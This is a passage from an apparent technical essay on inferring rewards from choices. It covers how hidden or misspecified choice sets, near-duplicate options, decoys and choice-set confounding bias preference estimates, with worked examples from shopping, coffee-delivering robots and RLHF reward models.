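Guevara also worked out the correction for a set containing every option a person has chosen. It is proportional to m/P, where m is the number of times the person chose an option and P is the probability of choosing it. Over a long history, m becomes proportional to P, so the ratio is the same for every option in the set and the correction cancels.

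Guevara (2026) turned this argument into a proof in *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set*. The proof assumes that choices follow the logit model and that the person's choice set, the attributes of the options and the weights stay the same. Under these assumptions, the estimate converges on the truth as both the number of people and the number of past choices per person go to infinity.

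Short histories make preferences look weaker than they are. In the example with options 0 and 1, the estimated weight is 0 with one past choice, 0.77 with five and 0.96 with ten, even with an unlimited number of people. As in the two shopping trips, this happens because a person enters the calculation only if they have chosen both options at least once, which favours people whose choices happened to be more evenly split.

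Guevara's simulations show the same shrinkage. A thousand simulated people each considered 10 of 100 options and gave three attributes weights of 0.5, 1 and −2. With five past choices per person, the average estimates were 0.19, 0.37 and −0.75, about 37 per cent of the true weights. But the ratio between the first two estimates was within 5 per cent of its true value, whereas assuming that people considered all 100 options made it 32 per cent too high.

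Guevara judges the method by such ratios and leaves open whether it is consistent when the number of past choices is fixed. The two-option example shows that it isn't consistent for the size of a weight, but doesn't settle whether it is consistent for ratios. The ratios matter most for a robot because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which movement is best, though it does change how certain the robot is.

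The ratios were less reliable when the attributes changed from one choice to the next. With five past choices, the ratio was 13 per cent too low. The bias became negligible only with 40 past choices, when three quarters of the histories contained all ten real options.

### What follows for demonstrations

These results come from research on shoppers, travellers and home buyers. Neither Guevara nor Crawford and colleagues discuss applying them to robots, so that application is an inference from the theorem.

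A user's earlier demonstrations are a safe source of real options if the user's abilities haven't changed. But the robot would need many demonstrations, and the choice set changes while a user is learning the controls.

Alternatives generated from a demonstration are more doubtful because they generally aren't symmetric. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm, for example, adds simpler versions of whatever the user showed. Suppose a user can deliver a coffee cup empty, a quarter full or half full, and a robot always compares the demonstration with the next emptier cup. If the user shows 1/2, the set is {1/4, 1/2}, and if the user shows 1/4, it is {0, 1/4}. The demonstrated cup is the fuller one in both sets, so at β = 4 the posterior for "keep" is 0.73 in either case.

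A user who wants to spill the coffee would usually show an empty cup. The robot learns nothing from this because no emptier cup exists. But about a third of this user's demonstrations would be slips that leave some coffee in the cup, and each slip multiplies the odds of "keep" by 2.7. After ten demonstrations with three slips, the odds would be 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward, even though the robot would have compared only options that the user really had.

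Simpler alternatives can still be useful, as the joystick study with students showed. If a designer has good reason to believe that people's demonstrations are better than simpler versions of them, comparing the two lets the robot use that belief to infer the reward. But the robot's conclusion then comes partly from the designer's belief, and further demonstrations can't show whether that belief is wrong.

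Random noise is symmetric if the robot adds a single noisy copy of the demonstration and the noise is equally likely to push in either direction. Adding noise to the copy would then be as likely to produce the demonstration as the other way around. With several copies, the symmetry is lost because the demonstration tends to sit in the middle of them. A designer could calculate the correction for random noise, or sort movements into fixed groups in advance and compare each demonstration only with other movements in its group. Both remedies still require the user to have been capable of the alternatives.

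Methods such as guided cost learning estimate the denominator from sampled trajectories, which is harmless only if the trajectories come from options the person really had. These methods weight the samples to correct for how the algorithm drew them. With enough samples, they estimate the sum accurately, but the sum may be over the wrong set of options. In the example where the person has only 0 and 1 but physics also permits 2, perfect sampling still leads to a weight of −0.41.

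## Recovering preferences when the real options are hidden

The theorem about partial lists helps little with a new shopper or a single demonstration, when the learner can be sure only that the chosen option was available. The learner then has to infer both what the person wants and what options they had from the same choices.

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) describes two extremes. If a person considers every feasible option, their choice shows that they prefer the chosen option to all the others. If they have only one option, their choice shows nothing about their preferences. In all other cases, the choice depends on both preferences and availability, and doesn't by itself show how much each contributed.

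Manski's 1977 model, which averages over the possible choice sets, expresses this as a formula:

P(c) = Σ m(D) · P(c | r, D), with the sum over every possible choice set D.

Here m(D) is the probability that the person's choice set is D, and P(c | r, D) is the usual choice formula, or 0 if D doesn't contain c. Choice data reveal only the left-hand side, and many combinations of m and r produce the same value.

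Suppose a shopper always notices the flashy pack of peanuts but only sometimes notices the plain one, and buys the plain one on 20 per cent of trips. Each row below fits that figure equally well.

| Trips on which the shopper notices both packs | Share of those trips on which they buy the plain pack | Reward of plain minus flashy (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 80% | +1.39 |

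In the top row the shopper dislikes the plain pack, while in the bottom row they like it but rarely see it. Recording another thousand trips would only confirm the 20 per cent, without showing which row is correct.

Simplifying the model doesn't remove the problem. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, notes that applied researchers often use a special case that Manski also proposed, in which each option enters the choice set independently with its own probability and at least one option is always available. With 20 options, this cuts the unknown probabilities from more than a million to at most 19. But the peanut example already has this form, and it still has two unknowns and only one observed number.

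### How large the error can be

Simulations can measure the error because the researcher knows the true preferences. *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures* (Li, Adamowicz and Swait, 2015) examines the models that economists use to value environmental changes in money. The simulated people ruled out options using cutoffs, such as a maximum acceptable price. Standard models that left out this step or represented it incorrectly underestimated the value of changes by 30 to 50 per cent.

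Campbell (2026), in *The Choice Set Matters*, shows that an estimate can even have the wrong sign. A model fitted to a standard data set on 24 breakfast cereals in 94 markets gave an income–price effect of +13.96, meaning that richer people were less sensitive to price. Campbell used this model to simulate a world with an extra shop, which opened only in the richer half of the markets and sold a sweeter, premium version of every cereal at the same price as the original.

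A researcher who knew about both kinds of shop would recover +13.96 exactly. One who knew only about the regular shops, and counted purchases from the other kind as buying nothing, would get −2.36 and conclude that richer people were more sensitive to price. The likely reason is that regular shops sell less in the richer markets because their customers have gone elsewhere. Income enters the fitted model only through its interaction with price, so the lost sales show up as greater sensitivity to price.

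The simulation shows that the sign can flip, but the missing shop is so large that a researcher would be unlikely to overlook it. The fitted weight on sugar implies that each premium cereal outsells its regular version by about 3.4 to 1, so the missing shop makes more than three quarters of all cereal sales in the richer markets.

The theorem about partial lists allows real options to be omitted only if the learner drops any choice outside its list. This researcher has instead recorded those choices as decisions to buy nothing. Campbell also removed luxury brands from data on American car sales between 1971 and 1990. When the simple logit model was exactly right, the estimated responses to price hardly changed. In a model where tastes vary between buyers, they often changed by 20 to 30 per cent, even when that model was exactly right.

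### Repeated choices

Watching the same people choose several times can show whether they dislike an option or don't notice it. Suppose each shopper always notices the same packs. If everyone notices both packs and buys the plain one 20 per cent of the time, a shopper who has bought it once has a 20 per cent chance of buying it on the next trip. If only a quarter of shoppers notice the plain pack, and they buy it 80 per cent of the time, a shopper who has bought it once must be in that quarter and has an 80 per cent chance of buying it again.

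Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, turned this idea into a general method for estimating how common each choice set is and how people choose from it. The method doesn't assume a logit model, and it allows people with different choice sets to have different tastes. It requires at least three choices per person, all made from the same choice set. In the basic version, a person's choices must also be independent of one another, given the choice set and recorded facts such as prices.

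A further condition is that no choice set produces a pattern of choices that a mixture of the other choice sets could also produce. In the peanut example, data with only one purchase per shopper fail this condition if some shoppers may notice only the plain pack. A group that notices both packs and buys the plain one 20 per cent of the time looks the same as a group in which 80 per cent notice only the flashy pack and 20 per cent notice only the plain one. Longer purchase histories distinguish the two cases, because only shoppers who notice both packs ever switch between them.

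With n options, 2n + 1 choices per person always satisfy the condition, so five choices are enough for two packs and eleven for five levels of coffee. Three choices are enough if the possible sets are nested, so that each contains the next smaller one. In Aguiar and Kashaev's example of people choosing restaurants, a cyclist can reach every restaurant that a pedestrian can, and a driver can reach all of those and more. Joystick users might fit the same pattern if skilled users can do everything that beginners can.

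The method needs data from many people. In simulations with five options, five nested sets and three choices each, it identified all five sets correctly in 29 per cent of trials with 2,000 people and 94 per cent of trials with 50,000.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied it to 47,509 American households, using three consecutive breakfast cereal purchases per household. They grouped the cereals into five brands (General Mills, Kellogg, Quaker, store brands and all others) and the households into 34 markets. They estimated that about 40 per cent of households considered all five brands and about 16 per cent considered only one. Roughly 58 per cent considered Quaker, compared with about 80 per cent for each of the other brands.

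The estimated ranking of brands also changed. Under the assumption that every household considered all five brands, General Mills was the favourite in four of the five largest markets. Among households that the method identified as considering all five, it was the favourite in only one. Kellogg was the favourite in two markets and the "other" brands in one. In the remaining market, the method found no households that considered all five.

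Some of these changes are tiny. In one market Kellogg beat General Mills by 32.0 to 31.9 per cent, and Aguiar and Kashaev don't provide margins of error that account for uncertainty about the choice sets. The clearest change is in the market where the "other" brands came first, with a share that rose from 17 to 50 per cent. (The paper's text attributes a gap of this size to Kellogg in a different market, but its tables show it here.)

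Households that considered different brands also had different tastes. In the largest market, households that considered everything except Quaker bought the "other" brands 65 per cent of the time, while those that considered all five bought them 13 per cent of the time. If their tastes were the same, removing Quaker would raise that 13 per cent only to about 14 per cent under a logit model. Price sensitivity also differed. The price coefficient was −5.8 for households that considered every brand and −56.5 for those that left out only Quaker. Assuming that all households considered every brand gave a coefficient of −16.1.

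The method assumes people choose each option in their choice set at least some of the time, which is a weakness for reward inference. If someone sees the Quaker boxes every week but never buys one because they can't stand them, the method classes Quaker as an option they didn't consider. This may not matter for predicting sales, but a reward learner would lose its strongest evidence of what people dislike.

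### Changing what people notice

A shop could move the plain pack to eye level, which should change how many shoppers notice it but not how much they like it. If everyone had already noticed the pack, sales would stay at 20 per cent. If they double to 40 per cent, sales must have been low partly because some shoppers hadn't noticed it.

But the doubling doesn't show how much people like the pack. The share of shoppers who notice it may have risen from 25 to 50 per cent, with 80 per cent of them buying it, or from 50 to 100 per cent, with 40 per cent buying it. To find out which, the shop would need either a display that nobody could miss or data on repeated purchases to combine with the change. Aguiar and Kashaev take the second approach. They show that their method can recover how people would choose from any possible choice set if some variable affects only the choice sets and varies enough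 to produce all of them.

They suggest advertising as such a variable, since in many settings it makes people aware of a product without changing their tastes. But many advertisements are meant to make people like a product more. If an advertisement does both, a learner that attributes the whole increase in sales to attention will underestimate the advertisement's effect on preferences.

### Uneven responses to price

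Price changes can also reveal inattention. If shoppers always compared both packs, only the price difference would matter. Cutting the plain pack's price by 10p would then move as many shoppers to it as adding 10p to the flashy pack's price. Suppose the price cut moves 5 shoppers in 100 but the price rise moves only 2. The other 3 probably moved because the lower price made them notice the plain pack.

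Dividing those 3 by the plain pack's original 20 per cent share gives the proportional increase in attention, about 15 per cent. That could mean a rise from 25 to 29 per cent of shoppers or from 80 to 92 per cent, so one price change isn't enough to find the actual level of attention.

Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl developed a method based on this kind of asymmetry. According to Molinari, it requires every option to have a characteristic, such as price, that varies widely and doesn't affect whether people consider the other options. It also assumes that differences in taste are unrelated to differences in attention. Aguiar and Kashaev point out that some important models of limited attention don't produce the asymmetry, so its absence doesn't prove that people considered every option.

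### Removing an option nobody chose

Suppose a shop stocks flashy, plain and organic peanuts, and a shopper buys the plain pack. The shop stops selling the organic pack, and the shopper switches to the flashy one. If the shopper had never noticed the organic pack, removing it should have made no difference. So they had noticed it, and had preferred the plain pack. (The switch doesn't show whether they prefer plain to flashy, because they may not have considered both at the same time.)

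Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay published a theory of this kind in 2012. Molinari sets out a more general version by Cattaneo and colleagues, in which attention varies at random and preferences stay fixed. It assumes that removing an option never makes the person less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining options.

1. Split the occasions on which the person chooses c into those when they also considered b and those when they didn't.
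2. Removing b can't make the second kind less common.
3. If the person nevertheless chooses c less often after b has gone, some of their earlier choices must have been of the first kind. On those occasions they considered both options and picked c, so they prefer c to b.

This test doesn't need a list of what the person considered, but the pattern it relies on may never appear. A Boltzmann-rational person who considers everything is always more likely to choose c after b is removed, because there are fewer alternatives. The test also assumes that the person picks the best option they consider, so ordinary mistakes could lead to wrong conclusions. A decoy that makes another option look better can produce the same pattern even when the person considers every option.

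### Bounds instead of a single answer

A learner can also report the whole range of preferences that fit the data. In the peanut example, suppose that the shopper notices both packs on at least half of their trips, and that what they notice is unrelated to what they would prefer that day. On the remaining trips they may notice only one pack, which could be either. The 20 per cent figure then implies that they choose the plain pack on between 0 and 40 per cent of the trips when they notice both. The whole range is below half, so the learner can still conclude that the shopper usually prefers the flashy pack.

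The range is even wider if attention and preference may be related. The shopper may have noticed only the flashy pack on half of the trips, and might have preferred the plain one on all of those trips. They could therefore prefer the plain pack on anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent of trips, so the learner no longer knows which pack they usually prefer.

Barseghyan and colleagues avoid that assumption. Their main assumption about choice sets is that everyone has at least κ options, where κ is a number the researcher knows or assumes. If there are N feasible options and people always choose the best one they have, the chosen option must be among their N − κ + 1 favourites, since at most N − κ options can be missing.

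Suppose a user who makes no mistakes delivers a cup of coffee that is 3/4 full, one of five possible levels. If the robot assumes that the user had at least three options, this level must be among the user's three favourites, which fits the "keep" reward and rules out "spill". If the robot assumes only two options, both rewards fit and it learns nothing.

Overestimating κ can lead to a wrong conclusion. A less skilled user who wants to keep the coffee, but can deliver only an empty or 1/4-full cup, will deliver the 1/4-full cup. If the robot assumes that this user had three options, it rules out "keep" and accepts "spill". The method replaces a guess about the whole choice set with a guess about its size, which is easier but still affects the result.

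Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to car insurance. Households choose a deductible, the amount they pay on a claim before the insurer pays anything. A policy with a low deductible costs more each year, so choosing one can look like a strong fear of risk. Some earlier studies had estimated a fear of risk that seemed implausibly high, and other researchers responded by changing the theory of how people evaluate risk.

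Barseghyan and colleagues kept the standard theory but allowed for households having considered only some of the deductibles. Modest risk aversion could then explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively indifferent to risk. More than three quarters of households made choices that the model can explain only if they didn't consider every deductible. The method can't show why a household considered fewer. Its insurer may have quoted only some of the deductibles, or the household may have ruled out the high ones because it lacked the savings to pay them.

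### When the options depend on the person's tastes

Even a learner given the exact options each person saw can infer the wrong preferences if those options depended on the person's tastes. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, call this choice set confounding. Recommender systems cause it because they are built to show people things they will like.

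In one example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a cat over a dog three times out of four. The rest are dog people, who do the opposite. Nobody chooses a fish. Cat people usually see only a cat and a dog, while dog people usually see a fish as well.

| Options shown | Cat people among those who see them | Share who choose the dog | Share if everyone saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
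| Cat, dog | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 10% | 70% | 62.5% |

The fish has no effect on anyone, but the group shown it contains more dog people. A learner that doesn't know who the dog people are would wrongly conclude that a fish makes dogs more attractive. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that confounding can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, even if every individual follows a logit model. That includes the pattern used as evidence of preference in the removal test, so the test is unreliable on data pooled from many people unless the options were assigned independently of their tastes.

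Real data show signs of the same problem. Researchers have often used two surveys of San Franciscans' travel, one about trips to work and one about shopping trips, as evidence that the available alternatives change people's preferences. The people who prepared the data inferred each traveller's options from personal details. For example, they included walking if the trip was under four miles, and driving if the person had a licence and a car in the household. Tomlinson and colleagues found that a model in which alternatives affect preferences fitted much better than a plain logit, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the travellers' characteristics (p = 0.08 for work and 0.36 for shopping).

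One correction weights each observation by the inverse of the probability that the person would see those options. In the pet example, a cat person sees the two-animal set with probability 3/4 and a dog person with probability 1/4, so the dog person's choice gets three times the weight. Weighted this way, the two-animal group is one quarter cat people and three quarters dog people, like the population, and the share choosing the dog becomes 62.5 per cent.

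This works only if everyone has some chance of seeing every set in the data and the learner knows everything that influenced which set each person saw. The alternative is to include people's characteristics in the reward model, but those characteristics must then explain all the relevant differences in taste. That requirement is usually harder to meet, because a few personal details seldom explain everything someone likes, while a company may know exactly what its recommender used to choose the options.

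Tomlinson and colleagues tried the weighting method on hotel bookings from Expedia. Price seemed to matter much less after the correction than the large effect estimated before it, probably because the site had already selected hotels that suited the customer's other wishes, which left price as the main difference between them. The researchers had no bookings from randomly chosen lists of hotels to check the result against, and they had to approximate the probability of each list.

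The options a person sees can be evidence about their tastes. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped sessions at an online shop by the products people viewed, then fitted a separate logit model to each group. These models explained purchases better than a model whose groups were inferred from purchases alone. In Bayesian terms, the posterior gains a factor P(C | r), the probability that a person with reward r would see the set C. Leaving this factor out is harmless only if it is the same for every candidate reward.

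### What a reward learner could use

A company that runs its own recommender is in the best position to use these methods. It can record how likely it was to show each set of options, sometimes show options at random, and observe the same customers many times. It still won't know which of the displayed options people looked at.

A robot that helps one person at home has much less data, but it can estimate the reward and the choice set together. Suppose the coffee robot is unsure whether its user is a novice with the set {1/4, 1/2} or an expert who can manage all five levels. It considers novice and expert equally likely, and "keep" and "spill" equally likely for each. The user shows 1/2, and β = 4 as before. A novice shows 1/2 with probability 0.73 under "keep" and 0.27 under "spill". An expert shows it with probability 0.09 under either, because an expert would usually choose a cup nearer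 one of the extremes.

The demonstration therefore raises the probability that the user is a novice from 50 to 85 per cent, and gives "keep" a posterior of 0.70. That posterior would be 0.73 if the user were known to be a novice, and 0.50 if the robot assumed an expert. After three demonstrations of 1/2, it is 0.95, the same to two decimal places as if the choice set had been known from the start.

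This works because the robot considered the right set possible and the behaviour was unlikely under the alternative. Suppose instead that the possible sets are {1/4, 1/2} and {1/2, 3/4}. A user who wants to keep the coffee and has the first set shows 1/2 with probability 0.73, and so does a user who wants to spill it and has the second. The posterior for "keep" therefore stays at 0.50 however many times the user shows 1/2.

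A mistake by the user would help the robot here. If the user shows 1/2 five times and then 1/4 once, the 1/4 identifies the first set as the right one, and the posterior for "keep" jumps to 0.98. But reliable users make few mistakes, so the robot could wait a long time for one.

The robot could instead give the user better controls, which would serve the same purpose as moving the peanuts to eye level. If the new controls add options without removing any, a user who makes no mistakes and switches from 1/2 to a fuller cup must prefer the fuller cup. The robot can conclude this without knowing either choice set. If the user keeps showing 1/2, the new controls may not have added anything better, and the robot learns little.

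Aguiar and Kashaev, Barseghyan and colleagues, and Tomlinson and colleagues all tested their methods on consumers or travellers, so using them for robots would require new experiments. Many methods for learning rewards still assume that the available options are known, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in their tutorial.

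## Options counted or described differently

A learner that knows exactly what a person was able to do can still infer the wrong reward if it counts one option several times or describes an option in a way that leaves out what mattered to the person. The five classes of error don't cover either mistake.

### Counting near-copies

The coffee user can end up with a cup 1/4 full or 1/2 full, but many different movements deliver a half-full cup, such as moving the arm slightly higher or slightly faster. Suppose the learner lists ten of these movements as separate options, and only one movement that keeps the cup 1/4 full. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula includes a term for every listed movement, so the posterior changes even though what the user can do stays the same.

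| Step (β = 4, equal priors) | One of each | Ten copies of 1/2 | Ten copies of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator under "keep" | e + e² = 10.11 | e + 10e² = 76.61 | 10e + e² = 34.57 |
| Probability of the chosen movement under "keep" | 0.731 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Denominator under "spill" | 0.503 | 1.721 | 3.814 |
| Probability of the chosen movement under "spill" | 0.269 | 0.079 | 0.035 |
| Posterior for "keep" | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

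In the middle column, someone who wanted to spill the coffee has ten ways to show a half-full cup by mistake. The learner assigns that mistake a probability of 79 per cent instead of 27, so a half-full cup becomes weak evidence for "keep". In the last column, the learner assigns the same mistake a very low probability and becomes too confident in "keep".

With n copies of the chosen option and m copies of the rejected one, the odds of "keep" to "spill" are (n + m·e) / (n + m/e). Only the ratio of m to n matters, so listing every option ten times changes nothing. The odds stay between 1 and e², so the posterior probability of "keep" stays between 0.50 and 0.88, and copies can't reverse the conclusion. They can when the set has options on both sides of the chosen one. If a user can keep 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and shows 1/2, the correct posterior is 0.50, but listing the 3/4 option ten times lowers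 it to 0.21.

Robot movements vary continuously, so there is no natural way to count copies of a movement. The count depends on how a programmer samples the movements, not on what the user wants.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Gérard Debreu, who described it in 1960 using two recordings of the same piece of music.

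In the bus version, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Nobody has a new reason to stop driving, so half should still drive, with a quarter on each bus. The Boltzmann model instead predicts a third of commuters for each option, because independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one.

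A learner that infers rewards from choices makes the corresponding mistake. Before the blue bus arrives, it correctly infers that the car and the bus have equal rewards. Afterwards it observes shares of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, and at β = 1 it infers that the car's reward is ln 2, or 0.69, higher than that of either bus. With ten colours of bus, the difference would be ln 10, or 2.3.

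Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) produced this error in *RLHF and IIA* when they trained a reward model, which scores a language model's answers. They used answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. A large majority preferred GPT-4's answers. The reward model correctly scored these higher when each query contained one answer from each model, but it scored GPT-3.5's higher when each query contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

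This happens because the GPT-4 supporters split their votes. If 70 per cent of people prefer the informative style and choose evenly among its three answers, each gets about 23 per cent, while the concise answer gets 30. With three copies, the concise answer ranks first whenever the majority preferring the informative style is smaller than 75 per cent.

### Correcting for similarity

Bobu and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, changed the choice model so that similar trajectories share their influence. In simplified notation, the probability of choosing option c is

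P(c | r, C) ∝ [exp(β · r(c))] / [Σ s(c, c′)], with the sum over every c′ in C.

Here s(c, c′) measures how similar two options are. It is 1 for identical options and approaches 0 as they become more different. The sum therefore counts how many options resemble c, including c itself, and the formula divides c's weight by that count.

In the coffee example, suppose s is 1 between two half-full cups and 0 between a half-full cup and a quarter-full one. Each of the ten half-full options then has a weight of e²/10 under "keep". Together they have a total weight of e², the same as a single option, so the posterior returns to 0.73.

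Whether this repair is exact depends on the choice of s. If the designer sets the similarity between a half-full and a quarter-full cup at 0.1, the posterior rises only from 0.55 to 0.67. At 0.5, it rises only to 0.58, because the ten half-full cups count as partial copies of the quarter-full one and wrongly reduce its weight.

The two models also predict different behaviour. Suppose one path leads around an obstacle on the left and three nearly identical paths lead around it on the right, all equally good. The Boltzmann model counts four separate options and predicts that a quarter of people will go left. The corrected model treats the three paths on the right as almost one option, so it predicts that about half will. In a user study, Bobu and colleagues found that their corrected model explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did.

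The corrected model also made inference more accurate in simulations where the true reward was known. The researchers applied it to a robot arm that learned from users' demonstrations.

### Duplicates in pairwise comparisons

Showing people only two answers at a time prevents near-copies from splitting the vote within a question. But copies can still affect the result when people disagree, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. If one Bradley–Terry model describes everyone, the standard method converges on the right reward with enough data. If people have different tastes, there may be no single reward that fits every pair. The standard method then ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, and that average depends on how many copies of each answer the data contain.

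Suppose people compare descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food. Romance beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and art beats food 75 per cent of the time. Romance has the higher average, because its win rates add up to 1.20 and art's to 1.15. If someone adds a second, nearly identical food description, the totals become 1.80 for romance and 1.90 for art. Art now ranks first, although nobody's opinion of romance or art has changed.

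Adding a new option that isn't a copy can have the same effect. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a trained policy strongly favoured option B when the data contained only R and B. When the data also included a third option, the policy gave almost all its probability to R.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving similar answers less weight. They weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their illustration, answers are points on a square, and the answer at one corner has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-copy of it, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24.

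They tested this with descriptions of Paris, using a language model to play three types of annotator. Adding near-copies changed the highest-reward topic from romance to art under the standard method, while the weighted method gave roughly the same rewards as before. The researchers built the data to show the problem and don't claim that near-copies are common in real training data.

### Learning which options are similar

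A designer who uses either correction has to decide which options are similar. People's choices can reveal this, but not if people only compare options two at a time. Suppose the car, the red bus and the blue bus each win half of their comparisons with each of the others. That would happen if the buses were copies, and also if all three options were completely different. Offering all three together would distinguish the cases, because the car would get half of the choices if the buses were copies and a third if all three options were different.

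In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a model where people's rewards for different options follow a joint normal distribution, infinitely many patterns of correlation between the options produce exactly the same results in pairwise comparisons. Asking people to choose the best of three options provides enough information to identify the correlations.

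Bakshi and colleagues had only pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena, so they used outside information about which models were related. Across about 1.8 million votes, they found that people judged related models more decisively than a single score for each model would predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of the decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent.

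| Relationship between the two models | Multiplier on the predicted log-odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Same laboratory, different generation | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70 per cent to 76 per cent. One explanation is that related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote depends on the few details that differ. Another is that voters have different tastes for qualities that related models share. The data can't separate the two. Voters also declared more ties between related models, so they tended either to see no difference or to agree on which answer was better.

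This might matter for reward models, because their training data often pair two answers from the same language model. If people judge such pairs more decisively, a learner with a fixed β would overestimate the difference in reward. Bakshi and colleagues leave this unresolved. They found a multiplier of 1.17 in human judgements of summaries from the same model, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone.

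They also tested the red bus prediction directly by having four language models choose among three answers. Replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of answer A raised the odds of choosing the remaining answer over A by about 10 per cent. A perfect copy of an equally good answer would have doubled those odds, so the effect was weak. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the average effect was smaller still and could have been zero. The evidence from humans is weaker, because in a data set where 1,396 people rated two to four answers at once, the shift was clear for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

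### The last apple

A learner can also count the options correctly but leave out something that matters to the person choosing. In a 1993 example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest takes an apple when two are left in the basket but not when only one is, because taking the last one would be rude. Another guest who doesn't know this rule might take an apple either way. Both guests can make the same movements, but only the polite guest sees taking the last apple as a different act from taking one of two.

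A learner that sees only dinners with one apple left will conclude that the polite guest dislikes apples. If it sees both kinds of dinner, the evidence appears contradictory. Suppose it sees equal numbers of each, records only whether she gets an apple, and assumes β = 1. If z is e raised to the difference in reward between an apple and nothing, the likelihood of one choice of each kind is

[1 / (1 + z)] · [z / (1 + 2z)].

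The likelihood is highest when z = 1/√2, which gives a reward difference of −0.35. The learner concludes that she slightly dislikes apples. It predicts that she will take a lone apple 41 per cent of the time and one of two apples 59 per cent of the time, when the true figures are 0 and 100. The reward difference is negative because the learner counts the two apples as separate options. If it counted them as one, it would infer that she is indifferent.

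Adding the missing feature resolves the contradiction. The reward now has one weight for getting an apple and another for taking the last one. The guest's choices require the first weight to be positive and the sum of the two to be negative (for example, +2 and −5). IIA can hold again because taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options with different rewards.

In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, this repair changes the grounding function ψ, which maps an option to a behaviour regardless of what else was available. To recognise that an apple is the last one, a learner needs ψ(c, C), which depends on both the option c and the choice set C. A robot with this information could fetch the guest an apple from a full basket and leave the last one for someone else.

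### Features that can explain anything

The objection to this repair is that it can explain any behaviour, so no pattern of choices could count as inconsistent. If a guest took the last apple but refused one when there were two, for example, a learner could add a feature for "an apple from a basket of two" and give it a negative weight.

The mathematics of the universal logit supports the objection. In this choice model, described by Tomlinson and colleagues, each option can have a different reward in every choice set, so the model can reproduce any set of choice probabilities. With five options, it needs 80 rewards, one for each combination of an option and a set that contains it, whereas a fixed reward function needs five. The model fits every observed choice but can't predict choices from a set the learner hasn't seen.

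A designer can limit the problem by choosing the features in advance and testing them on new choices. If the relevant feature is "leaves none for the other guests", the polite guest should also refuse the last biscuit, but take the last apple when she is alone. A feature that applies only to baskets of two apples predicts neither choice, but both features fit the original dinners equally well, so the designer has to use judgement or collect more data to choose between them.

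Tomlinson and colleagues use two models that let the choice set affect the options' rewards, but only in limited ways. In one, each option raises or lowers the reward of every other option by a separate fixed amount, so five options require 20 numbers. The other describes options by their features and lets the importance of each feature depend on the average features of the choice set. With two features, it requires six numbers, however many options there are.

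### Decoys and compromises

Sometimes the other options on a menu affect a choice for reasons that the person might not endorse. Suppose a shop sells a small, cheap pack of peanuts and a large, expensive one, and each gets half of the sales. The shop then adds a medium pack at the same price as the large one. This makes the large pack look like a better deal, and sales shift to 60 per cent large, 38 per cent small and 2 per cent medium. Huber and colleagues described this decoy effect in 1982. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer from the original sales that the small and large packs have equal rewards, but from the new sales it would infer that the large pack's reward is higher by ln(60/38), or about 0.46.

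The compromise effect, which Simonson described in 1989, is people's tendency to favour options in the middle. A customer might choose an £8 bottle of wine over a £15 one, but choose the £15 bottle when the shop also offers one at £30. As β grows very large, the first choice requires the £8 bottle's reward to be at least as high as the £15 bottle's, and the second requires the reverse. Both conditions hold only if the rewards are equal, which would make the customer's consistent choices look like chance.

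Correcting for similarity doesn't help with decoys. If a person's reward for each option doesn't depend on what else is offered, even if it varies randomly, the best of three options is also the best of any two that include it. Adding an option therefore can't increase another's share. The correction makes the prediction worse, because a decoy resembles the option it helps. If the learner treated the medium and large packs as near-copies, it would halve the large pack's weight and predict that the pack's share would fall to about a third.

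As in the apple example, a designer could add a feature, such as "better value than another pack on the shelf". This would improve the fit, but the robot would then treat the comparison as something the shopper wants. The polite guest would probably agree that she cares about leaving an apple for others, whereas a shopper who learned about the decoy might say it had misled them. If so, the learner should treat the decoy's effect as a mistake, but it can't tell from sales figures alone which menu reveals what the shopper really wants.

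As with the fish in the pet example, sales data can suggest a decoy effect where there is none if the shop offers different menus to people with different tastes.

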